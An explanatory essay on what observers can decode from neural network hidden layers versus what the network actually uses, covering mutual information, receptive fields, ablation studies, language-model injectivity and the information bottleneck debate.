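# What an observer can read from a neural network's hidden layer and what the network uses

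## What does it mean for a hidden layer to carry information about something?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through a series of stages called layers. A textbook chapter, *Feedforward Neural Networks*, writes the simplest kind of network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))), where each function takes a list of numbers and returns another. The last function is the output layer, and the ones before it are the hidden layers. Each position in a layer's list is a unit, and the number there for a given input is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the functions until the outputs are right, but it doesn't assign a meaning to any unit, so anyone who wants to know what goes on in a hidden layer has to work it out from the activations.

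Researchers usually start by picking a condition, a property of the input or the situation, such as the shape of an object in a picture, the part of speech of a word, or whether a statement is true. They run the network on many inputs, record the layer's activations and check whether these vary with the condition. If they do, we might say that the layer carries information about the condition. This could mean that an observer, an outside analyst, can infer the condition from the recorded activations, or that the condition makes a difference to the downstream network, the later layers that turn the activations into the output.

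Neuroscientists met this ambiguity first. An experimenter may be able to work out what an animal is looking at from the firing of a cell in its visual cortex, even if the rest of the brain doesn't respond to that firing. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) called the two viewpoints "experimenter-as-receiver" and "cortex-as-receiver". They argued that much of cognitive neuroscience implicitly measures what the experimenter can decode when it is meant to measure what the cortex receives. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial networks work inside, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They separate all the information that could be decoded from a layer from the information that later computations actually decode. The gap looks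 wide in practice. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) cites several studies of vision and language in which hidden layers keep far more structure than any single output appears to use.

### Measuring information in bits

Information theory gives "carries information" a number, and it starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a condition S is

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s)),

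where the sum runs over the possible values s and p(s) is the probability of each. Entropy is, roughly, the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the value. A fair coin takes one question and has an entropy of 1 bit; four equally common shapes have 2 bits; a condition that never changes has none. (With natural logarithms in the formula, the unit is the nat.) The entropies of independent conditions add up, so two separate fair coins have 2 bits between them.

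Now let R be the response of the layer, the whole list of activations on an input. The conditional entropy H(S|R) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once one has seen R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R).

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the condition that seeing the response removes. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, work through an example of two linked coins, each fair by itself, that land the same way up 80% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a noisy unit that matches a condition with two equally likely values 80% of the time. Before an observer sees the unit, the uncertainty about the condition is 1 bit. Afterwards, whichever value the unit shows, the condition matches it with 80% probability, which leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The unit therefore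 carries about 0.28 bits about the condition. Since 0.28 bits is enough here to guess correctly 80% of the time, a small figure in a real recording does not necessarily mean that an observer would guess poorly.

Mutual information is never negative, cannot exceed H(S), and is zero only when condition and response are statistically independent. It can also detect relations of any form. Timme and Lapish simulated one pair of variables with a linear relation and two with nonlinear relations. The correlation coefficient detected only the linear relation, while mutual information detected all three. But mutual information doesn't show what form a relation takes. Timme and Lapish point out that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, we learn only that their activity is related to some extent, not whether one excites or inhibits the other.

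The amount of information a layer carries about something also depends on the distribution of inputs. An observer who shows a network only red objects will measure zero bits about colour in every layer, because colour then has no entropy to reduce. This is true even if the activations would track colour closely across more varied objects.

If a later response R′ depends on the condition S only through an earlier response R, then I(S;R′) ≤ I(S;R). This is the data processing inequality, and it means that processing can keep or lose information about the condition but cannot create any. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) applies the inequality along a whole network. Each layer holds at most as much information about an image's category as the layer before it, so no layer holds more than the raw pixels. If a connection skips a layer, however, later layers can hold information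 that the skipped layer lacks. Later layers put the information in a form that makes the category easier to extract, but plain mutual information does not measure ease of extraction.

### The observer and the downstream network

The inequality also applies to whatever an observer does with the recordings. A guess computed from R is one more processing step, so it can't convey more about S than I(S;R). *Temporary Unilateral Hearing Loss Impairs Spatial Auditory Information Processing in Neurons*, a study of auditory neurons, accordingly treats mutual information as the upper bound for even the best decoder. To reach that bound, an observer needs to know the joint distribution of condition and response, which gives how often each pattern of activations occurs with each value of the condition. Real observers know less, and a variant of mutual information called usable information accounts for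 a limited readout.

The downstream network applies one fixed function, set by its weights, to the activations. Any difference between activations to which that function is insensitive has no effect on the output, however informative it would be to an analyst. If the output depends on the input only through the layer, it cannot carry more information about a condition than the layer does, and it may carry far less. *Category learning in deep neural networks* makes a similar distinction between coding and decoding. The coding layers do best by preserving as much information about the category as they can, whatever the decoding part does with it. The decoding part has to build the best estimate it can from what it receives, even if the coding layers are poor.

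### Five units, two networks

A layer small enough to check by hand makes the difference concrete. Suppose that every input shows a single object with four properties: shape (round or square), colour (red or blue), texture (smooth or rough) and motion (left or right). Write each as 0 or 1. Each value occurs half the time, independently of the others, so there are sixteen equally common inputs and 4 bits of entropy in all. The hidden layer has five units:

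- h1 = shape
- h2 = colour
- h3 = texture
- h4 = texture XOR motion
- h5 = shape again, but with no outgoing connection

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

Two networks share this layer and everything before it. Network A outputs h1. Network B outputs h3 XOR h4, which requires at least one more hidden layer. *The XOR Problem*, a university course chapter, proves that a single layer of threshold units cannot compute XOR. Adding one hidden layer makes it possible.

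Anyone who sees h1 knows the shape, so H(shape|R) is 0 and the layer holds 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about shape. Similarly, h2 reveals the colour and h3 reveals the texture, so the layer also holds 1 bit about each.

The layer as a whole carries 1 bit about motion, but no single unit carries any information about it. Suppose an observer records only h4 and finds a 1. Texture and motion must then differ, so the object is either smooth and moving right (texture 0, motion 1) or rough and moving left (texture 1, motion 0). These two cases are equally likely, so h4 alone carries 0 bits about motion. So does h3 alone, because texture is independent of motion. Together, the two activations determine motion exactly, since h3 XOR h4 is texture XOR texture XOR motion, and the two textures cancel.

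Timme and Lapish call information of this kind synergistic. They call the opposite case redundant, as with h1 and h5, which each give the full bit about shape and together give no more than that one bit. Encryption can use the same arrangement as h3 and h4. In an example from de-Wit and colleagues, a sender combines a message, bit by bit, with random noise and gives the noise to the intended receiver as a key. To everyone without the key, the message looks like noise. In the five-unit layer, motion is the message, texture is the key and h4 is the encrypted text, but the layer also contains the key, in h3. Network B combines the two units, and a unit somewhere after the layer follows motion exactly. This doesn't break the data processing inequality, which limits the information in whole layers, because the information now in one unit was already in the earlier layer, spread across two.

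We can also easily work out each condition's effect on the outputs by changing one of the object's four properties at a time and checking whether the output changes.

| Condition | Bits in the layer | Units that reveal it | Changes A's output? | Changes B's output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | h1 or h5 | yes | no |
| Colour | 1 | h2 | no | no |
| Texture | 1 | h3 | no | no |
| Motion | 1 | h3 and h4 together | no | yes |

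Network A uses only shape and network B uses only motion, but their activations in this layer are identical on every input. Any analysis that takes in only the conditions and these activations must therefore return the same answer for both networks. Which feature a network uses also depends on what it computes after this layer.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines its three terms separately. A layer encodes a condition if the mutual information between them exceeds zero by some margin, so encoding is a property of the layer and the condition. Decodability also depends on a family of readouts and a tolerance for error. A classifier uses a condition if forcing the condition to a different value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. Su and Zhang write that this "belongs to f, not to φ", where f is the classifier and φ is the layer. They prove that a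 condition can be decodable without being used by giving an example in which a layer has two independent parts, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A readout recovers M perfectly, but the output never responds to M. Colour in network A is likewise decodable but unused.

In network B, if the object turns from smooth to rough, h3 and h4 both flip, the flips cancel, and the output does not change. If someone flips h3 alone, the output changes. So network B depends on h3, whose activation is simply the texture, but does not depend on texture. Whether a network uses a unit and whether it uses the condition the unit follows are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one can mislead about the other. An observer who found the idle copy h5 and concluded that network A relies on shape through h5 would be right about the condition but wrong about the unit, and the same conclusion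 about network B would be wrong about both.

The example is simpler than any trained network because its units have no noise and its conditions are independent, which real conditions seldom are. If most round objects were red, h1 would also carry some information about colour, and network A's output would tend to correlate with colour even though the network doesn't use it.

### Ways to study a layer

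Three families of method read a layer without changing it. Single-unit analysis identifies which inputs raise or lower each unit's activation. Information measures estimate I(S;R) from recordings, for one unit or many together. Probes are classifiers or regressors that an observer trains to predict the condition from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that a probe's success shows that a condition is decodable but leaves open whether the network depends on it, since a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Interventions, the fourth family, change the activations during a run, for instance by removing the trace of a condition or swapping in activations from another input, and measure the effect on the output. Applied to the five-unit layer, the three reading methods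 would give identical results for networks A and B, but even a simple intervention such as flipping h1 would distinguish them.

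## What do the receptive fields of single units tell an observer?

A unit's receptive field is the part or pattern of the input that changes its activation. Its tuning curve gives its average activation for each value of a condition, such as the angle of a line. Neuroscientists measured both in single brain cells decades before anyone trained a deep network. Hu and colleagues argue that research on image networks has since developed in much the same way, with researchers first discovering selective units and then doubting how much those units explain.

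### Measuring a receptive field

The most direct method is to vary the stimulus and record the response. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats spots, bars and edges of light while recording from single cells in the visual cortex. Many cells fired strongly when an edge was at a particular angle and in a particular place, and weakly or not at all when the angle changed. A plot of a cell's firing rate against the angle is its tuning curve. However, the experimenter has to choose the stimuli, so testing a cell only with bars produces a tuning curve for bars but doesn't show what else might excite the cell.

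Reverse correlation requires less guessing. The experimenter shows random patterns and works back from the responses to the features that produced them. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, r = Σ wⱼxⱼ, and each pixel xⱼ varies independently around zero with variance σ². The average product of the response and pixel j is then

E[r xⱼ] = σ²wⱼ,

because the products of pixel j with the other pixels average out to zero. Up to a constant, these averages are the unit's weights, and plotting them as an image shows the receptive field. The method can fail for a unit that combines its inputs nonlinearly. In the five-unit layer, h4 is texture XOR motion, and over random inputs it is uncorrelated with either property. Reverse correlation would give h4 an empty receptive field, although texture and motion completely determine its activation.

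In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) used mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relations that correlation misses (though not h4's, since neither property alone carries any information about h4). They trained a network to recognise 2,000 computer-generated faces, randomly varied a face's 3D shape or surface texture, and measured the mutual information between each point on the face and the output unit for that identity. For one face, the output unit varied with the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead. But the network still identified the face every time when only its shape varied, so these features changed the output unit's value without changing the decision.

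Researchers can also search a large collection of images for the ones that excite a unit most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did this with 200,000 images in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They made about 5,000 copies of each of a unit's top images, covered a small patch in a different place in each copy, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They then averaged the resulting maps to get the unit's receptive field. After the last convolutional layer, the network's wiring allows a unit to respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured fields averaged only 72 pixels wide. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) likewise found that the effective field takes up a fraction of the theoretical one, and that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve.

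### From a response back to the condition

A tuning curve goes from the condition to the response, while an observer wants to go from the response to the condition. This takes more than the average response. The observer needs p(r|s), the probability of each response r given each value s of the condition. In a brain, responses vary even when the stimulus is repeated. An artificial network usually gives the same activations whenever it processes the same image, but two images of dogs differ in many other ways, and a unit's activation varies with those too. An observer who knows p(r|s), and how common each value of the condition is, can apply Bayes' rule:

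p(s|r) = p(r|s) p(s) / p(r).

Suppose a unit is active in 90% of images that contain a dog and 20% of those that don't, and that half of all images contain a dog. The unit is then active in 55% of images. When it is active, the probability of a dog is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. When it is inactive, the probability is 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. These two cases leave 0.68 and 0.50 bits of uncertainty, which average to 0.60 bits when weighted by how often each occurs. The uncertainty was 1 bit before observing the unit, so the unit carries 0.40 bits about whether there is a dog.

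If only one image in ten contains a dog, the same unit carries just 0.14 bits, and the probability of a dog when it is active falls to 33%. The rarity of an object matters for real units too. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit in a scene classifier that responded to airplanes. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, two of which are airplanes. A threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on other objects. The dog unit would score 85% by this measure. But if only 2 images in 1,000 showed an airplane, and a unit detected them with the dog unit's error rates, more than 99% of the images that activated it would not show an airplane.

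A related problem is that a unit's top images show which conditions tend to be present when its activation is very high, but not how often the unit stays inactive when those conditions are present. In an image generator, Bau and colleagues found a unit that tended to be active when the generated picture contained a large window, and a threshold on its activation predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy. But the generator often produced large windows without activating the unit, which top images would not have shown.

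### Redundancy and synergy between two units

Now suppose the observer records two dog units, each with the rates above, whose errors are independent. Among images with a dog, knowing whether one unit is active doesn't change the probability that the other is active, and the same is true among images without a dog.

| Units active | Images with a dog | Images without a dog | Probability of a dog |
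|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 4% | 95% |
| Exactly one | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Neither | 1% | 64% | 2% |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.39 bits, so the pair carries 0.61 bits. Adding the two units' separate amounts would give 0.79. A general identity accounts for the difference:

I(S;R₁,R₂) = I(S;R₁) + I(S;R₂) − I(R₁;R₂) + I(R₁;R₂|S).

I(R₁;R₂) is the information the two units carry about each other, and I(R₁;R₂|S) is what they still carry about each other once we know the condition. For the dog units, I(R₁;R₂|S) is zero because their errors are independent. I(R₁;R₂) is 0.18 bits of overlap, or redundancy, because dogs tend to activate both units, so each partly predicts the other.

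For h3 and h4, the same identity shows synergy. Every term on the right is zero except the last, which is 1 bit because, once we know the motion, h3 determines h4 exactly. An observer who added up the information in single units would therefore overestimate the information in the dog units and miss all the information that h3 and h4 together carry about motion.

The identity gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, so the two can cancel out in a pair of units. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of difference to compare a hidden layer with the output. In the layer just before the output, the main patterns of activity carried information about many features of a face, but only some of those features also varied with the output. This is close to separating what an observer can read from what the network uses. However, the comparison relies on features and outputs varying together,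 which can happen without one affecting the other. Any synergy would also make the overlap look smaller than it is.

### From edge cells to object detectors

After Hubel and Wiesel's work, neuroscientists found cells that responded to faces. Hu and colleagues recount that these cells at first seemed to explain how the brain represents objects, but researchers later turned to the information that many cells carry jointly. Research on image networks also started with single units.

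In 2014, Zhou and colleagues studied a network trained on 2.4 million images to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They showed paid workers the 60 image regions that most excited each unit, and asked them to name the common theme and mark any exceptions. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the regions fitted the theme. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple shapes, while later layers had more units that responded to whole objects, even though the training labels named only scenes. In another test, the researchers removed pieces of an image one by one, least important first, until the network got the scene wrong. For bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of the final images. Unlike the workers' labels alone, this result is evidence that the output depends on beds, but it doesn't identify the units involved.

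Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a calculation. They marked the places in each image where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the places that people had labelled as showing a given concept, such as a lamp or the colour blue. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. They counted a unit as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the total, which is a generous threshold. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

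They then tested whether it was meaningful to assign concepts to single units by applying a random rotation to the layer's 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. But a rotation loses no information, because it can be undone, and a network that undoes it at the next step gives exactly the same outputs. The number of units with a readable receptive field therefore doesn't measure how much information a layer holds, since it also depends on how training distributed that information among the units.

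An observer can also measure a tuning curve for any other single number computed from the network's input, not just for the original units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts all such numbers as units. They include weighted sums of neurons and the features found by a sparse autoencoder, an additional network trained to split a layer's activations into more interpretable parts.

### How many units must an observer record?

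Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, proposed a measure of how far a layer's information is spread across units. Partial information decomposition splits the mutual information between a condition and a layer into pieces that don't overlap, and identifies the groups of units that reveal each piece. Representational complexity is the average number of units needed to obtain a piece, weighted by the size of the pieces:

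C = (1 / I(S;R)) Σ Πₐmₐ.

Here Πₐ is the size of piece a in bits and mₐ is the smallest number of units that reveals it. If an observer can get a piece either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together, mₐ is 1. The measure equals 1 when single units reveal everything, and equals the number of units in the layer when an observer needs all of them to learn anything.

C is 1 when four equally common classes each have their own unit, which is active only for that class. Recording only one of the four units would give 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify the class, so a C of 1 doesn't mean that one fixed unit is enough. If four on/off units encode sixteen classes as binary numbers, C rises to 1.67. Ehrlich and colleagues obtained 1.89 for two units whose XOR gives the class, as with h3 and h4. They attribute the gap from 2 to how their method defines redundancy.

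They then applied the measure to a small network that classified handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of five units each. They restricted every activation to eight levels to keep the mutual information finite and meaningful. Across 20 training runs, complexity with respect to the digit fell during training and was lower in later layers than in earlier ones. Complexity also fell when the output encoded the digit in binary instead of using one unit per digit, and it ended up below the complexity of the binary code. This suggests that the layers were not simply coming to resemble the output. So at least in these networks, training made the digit easier to read from a few units.

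It is unclear how far this extends to larger networks. Five units give 7,579 possible pieces of information and six give over 7.8 million, so the full calculation quickly becomes infeasible. Recording a random sample of units doesn't solve the problem, because information that seems to require two of the sampled units might be available from a single unit outside the sample. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer to group units and treat each group as one. With groups of d units, the true complexity lies between the grouped value and d times that value. For a ten-unit layer grouped in pairs, complexity again fell during training, but for large groups the bounds are too loose to be very informative. The results also cover only information about the digit, which the network was trained to output. Information about conditions irrelevant to the task might be spread across units quite differently.

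### Does a selective unit matter to the network?

A unit may respond strongly to one class even if the network does not need it to recognise that class. Researchers can test whether the network needs the unit by deleting it, usually by holding its activation at zero, and measuring how much worse the network does. Deletion is an intervention with pitfalls of its own.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's selectivity as

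(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average across the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. They deleted units in three networks and compared selectivity with the resulting damage. In a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In an 11-layer classifier of small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units was again no more harmful than deleting unselective ones.

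Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiments with mutual information in place of the selectivity index, which gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over all classes had hidden the damage. They took a network trained on 365 kinds of scene and deleted a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least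 one class by more than 10 points.

The worst-affected of 365 classes will show some drop by chance, so this result needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues provided one by deleting random mixtures of units, which damaged individual classes less than deleting actual units did. They also confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to the loss in overall accuracy, but found that it is a good guide to the largest loss in any one class. They reconcile the two studies by arguing that each measured a different kind of importance, which I find convincing.

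A network's ability to recognize a class can depend largely on a few units. In 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by how much deleting each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting all four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and deleting the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy across all classes barely changed. When they kept only the top 20 and deleted the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes.

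Because Bau and colleagues chose these units for the damage their deletion caused, the experiment shows that important units can have readable receptive fields, but not that units with readable receptive fields are generally important. Their work on an image generator comes closer to testing that, because they chose the units whose activity best matched trees in the picture. Deleting the 20 best matches removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from 10,000 generated images and left buildings largely intact. The remaining trees suggest that other units contributed too. Redundancy can likewise make single deletions look harmless. If a network used both dog units, it would lose only 0.21 of the 0.61 bits when one was deleted.

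In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle deleted whole groups of selective units from networks that had learned from images without category labels. The recognition deficits differed depending on which category, such as faces or scenes, the deleted units were selective for.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, identified units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained networks, and used each network's activations to predict the responses of corresponding regions in people's brains. They fitted the predictions to brain scans for 485 images and tested them on another 515. Removing the selective units made little difference to the predictions, while using only those units made them substantially worse. This shows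 that an observer can find much of the selective units' information elsewhere in the layer. The networks could still depend heavily on the selective units, because the study did not measure how removing them affected the networks' own outputs. Hu and colleagues nonetheless cite it, alongside Morcos and colleagues, as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance to the task.

### What follows from a tuning curve

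For a single unit, the full distribution of responses and the frequency of each condition determine exactly how much information the unit carries, but only for that mix of inputs. An observer learns much less from a label such as "face-selective". In the same study, Dipani and Ratan Murty found that the face region's responses to individual images closely matched between people, with a median correlation of 0.98 after correcting for noise. The face-selective units of even the best network fell 0.32 short of the match between people. These units also exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and testing with a different set of images identified very different units as selective.

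A layer carries at least as much information about the condition as its most informative unit, because recording more units can't reduce what an observer knows. Measuring units one at a time gives no useful upper limit on the layer's information, as h3 and h4 show.

Tuning curves can only suggest tests of what a network uses, since networks A and B have the same five tuning curves but use different conditions. In practice, a unit's selectivity is some guide to the effect of deleting it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 scene classes, which class would suffer most if they deleted the unit. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for only 38% of units, though this is far better than chance.

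## How much information does a whole layer hold, and why can that number say little?

Recording a whole layer at once picks up information that single units miss, such as the motion of the object in h3 and h4. One natural measure of how much the layer holds is its mutual information with a condition or with the entire input. For many artificial networks, we can work out this value without recording anything, and it is the same before and after training.

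### Why the answer is often constant or infinite

Take a network without noise, so that an input X always produces the same activations R, and suppose that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. Anyone who sees R can then work out, in principle, which input produced it. H(X|R) is therefore zero, and

I(X;R) = H(X) − H(X|R) = H(X).

H(X) depends only on how often each input occurs, so training the network's weights can't change it. The five-unit layer has a different activation pattern for each of the sixteen inputs, so it holds the full 4 bits in both network A and network B.

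Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that this is normal when the activation function is invertible, meaning it always turns different numbers into different numbers. One example is tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A tanh unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs gives x and x′ the same activation only if w·(x − x′) = 0. For any pair of different inputs, the weights w that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with no volume. A set of 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million pairs, but even together their surfaces have no volume, so random weights avoid them all with probability one. A single unit with random weights therefore carries all 12 bits needed to tell 4,096 inputs apart, though most of those bits are in the later decimal places of its activation.

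With continuous inputs, the information is infinite. Suppose X is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a unit copies it. Each binary digit of the activation halves the range in which X could lie, which gives 1 bit, so the first k digits give k bits. Since no noise blurs the later digits, I(X;R) is at least k bits for every k. Passing the copy through tanh doesn't change this, because an observer can undo tanh.

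Information about a single condition S can't be infinite, as it never exceeds H(S). But if the activations identify the input, they carry exactly as much information about any condition as the input does:

I(S;R) = I(S;X).

Every layer of such an image network holds as much information as the raw pixels do about the category of the image and about the colour of its top left corner. The data processing inequality still holds, with equality at every step.

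Some networks do merge inputs. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is not invertible, and neither is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. But merging may be rare in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues reduced every activation in a digit classifier with max-pooling to one of two values. Almost all of the 10,000 test images still produced a unique pattern in every layer, throughout training.

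Estimates from a recording like that are useless as evidence about any particular condition. If every image in the sample has its own pattern, the patterns determine any labelling of those images, including one made by tossing a coin. The estimated information about the coin tosses would be the full 1 bit.

### Words and sentences

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the same argument about language. They studied BERT, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers that also depends on the rest of the sentence. Let X be the sentence and S a linguistic property, such as the part of speech of one of its words. Their theorem is that BERT's representations carry exactly as much information about S as the sentence does, provided that BERT never gives two different words in context the same representation. Under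 that assumption an ideal observer could run BERT backwards, so the data processing inequality applies twice:

I(S;X) ≥ I(S;BERT(X)) ≥ I(S;BERT⁻¹(BERT(X))) = I(S;X).

Neither processing the sentence nor undoing the processing can add information about S. Since undoing the processing recovers the original sentence, the layer must hold exactly as much information about S as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on BERT being good at language, and it would also apply to a sentence encrypted with a fixed key.

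Pimentel and colleagues call their assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, so they consider it extremely unlikely that two sentences share the same list. They accept the awkward consequence that, on this definition, searching for syntax in BERT's representations makes no sense, because we already know the representations contain as much information about it as the sentence does.

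Their measurements show how far an estimate can be from this ideal. They trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from BERT and from fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers whatever its context. BERT's representation identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information as fastText's. The English estimates were consistent with this. Of the initial 3.61 bits of uncertainty, 0.23 remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in Basque, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.29 with fastText, and the estimated information was higher for BERT in just five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. They recommended that researchers find a rigorous way to define how easy information is to extract.

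### Recovering the text from the activations

Training might in principle give different texts the same representation, so the claim that this never happens needed a proof. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supplied one for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Such a network processes a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden state, a list of activations, at each position. Each state depends only on the text up to that point, and the network predicts the next token from the last state. The paper proved that different texts almost surely produce different last states, which is what "injective" means here.

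The proof compares two texts s and s′ as the network's weights θ vary. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last states. The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that h isn't zero everywhere by constructing weights for which the two states differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two texts different last states with probability one. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, there are only finitely many pairs of texts, so this holds for all pairs at once. They also show that a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. The result therefore still holds after any finite number of training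 steps.

Someone could still engineer a collision, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting representations. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances in several language models. They compared the last states of every pair among 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten texts whose states were closest together. This produced more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and none collided.

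Nikolaou and colleagues then used the result to recover text from the activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, starts at the first position and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded state, then moves to the next position. It uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per text on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. But SIPIT needs the states at every position. Although the last state alone determines the text, they left an efficient method for recovering the text from it to future work.

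Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2's last layer. At each position, they adjusted a list of numbers until it produced nearly the right state, then looked for the nearest real tokens. With their standard settings, this recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly. A longer search that checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens raised the figure to 97.5%. The method recovered content words almost perfectly. Most failures involved common function words, whose starting representations lie close together. An observer can spot a failure without knowing the original text, because a wrong token doesn't reproduce the recorded state.

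These results have practical limits. Słowikowski and Majewski tested only a small, old model on very short texts, and on the same texts SIPIT was perfectly accurate and at least 27 times faster. Both methods also require a copy of the model's weights. Stored hidden states are still a privacy risk, because an observer who has the weights could use these methods to recover the text. But that observer can rerun the network thousands of times to decode a single token, which the network's later layers do not do.

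Nikolaou and colleagues draw the useful conclusion that the information is present in the last state even when a probe fails to find it. Their argument that injectivity gives probing and causal analysis a sound foundation is less convincing. The theorem already holds for random weights, so an untrained transformer's last state also determines the entire text and every property the text determines. The presence of the information therefore isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about it.

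### The information bottleneck dispute

A long dispute about how networks learn turned on whether the information in a layer falls during training. In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a method for compressing an input X into a representation R while keeping what is relevant to a target Y. It looks for the representation that minimises

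I(X;R) − β I(R;Y),

where β sets how much relevant information is worth relative to compression. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a deep network do something similar.

*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) describes a 2017 experiment in which Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small tanh network to sort all 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs into two classes. To estimate the information in each layer, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. Training appeared to begin with a fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the class, followed by a longer compression phase, in which they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that compression explains why deep networks do well on inputs they haven't seen.

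Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU in place of tanh and saw no compression phase, although ReLU networks also generalise well. They argued that the phase came from the shape of tanh, which pushes activations towards −1 and 1 as the weights grow, so that they pile up in the outermost bins. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression, but another group, using its own estimator, found compression in Saxe's counterexample. Of 21 experimental studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, six found compression, six did not and nine had mixed results.

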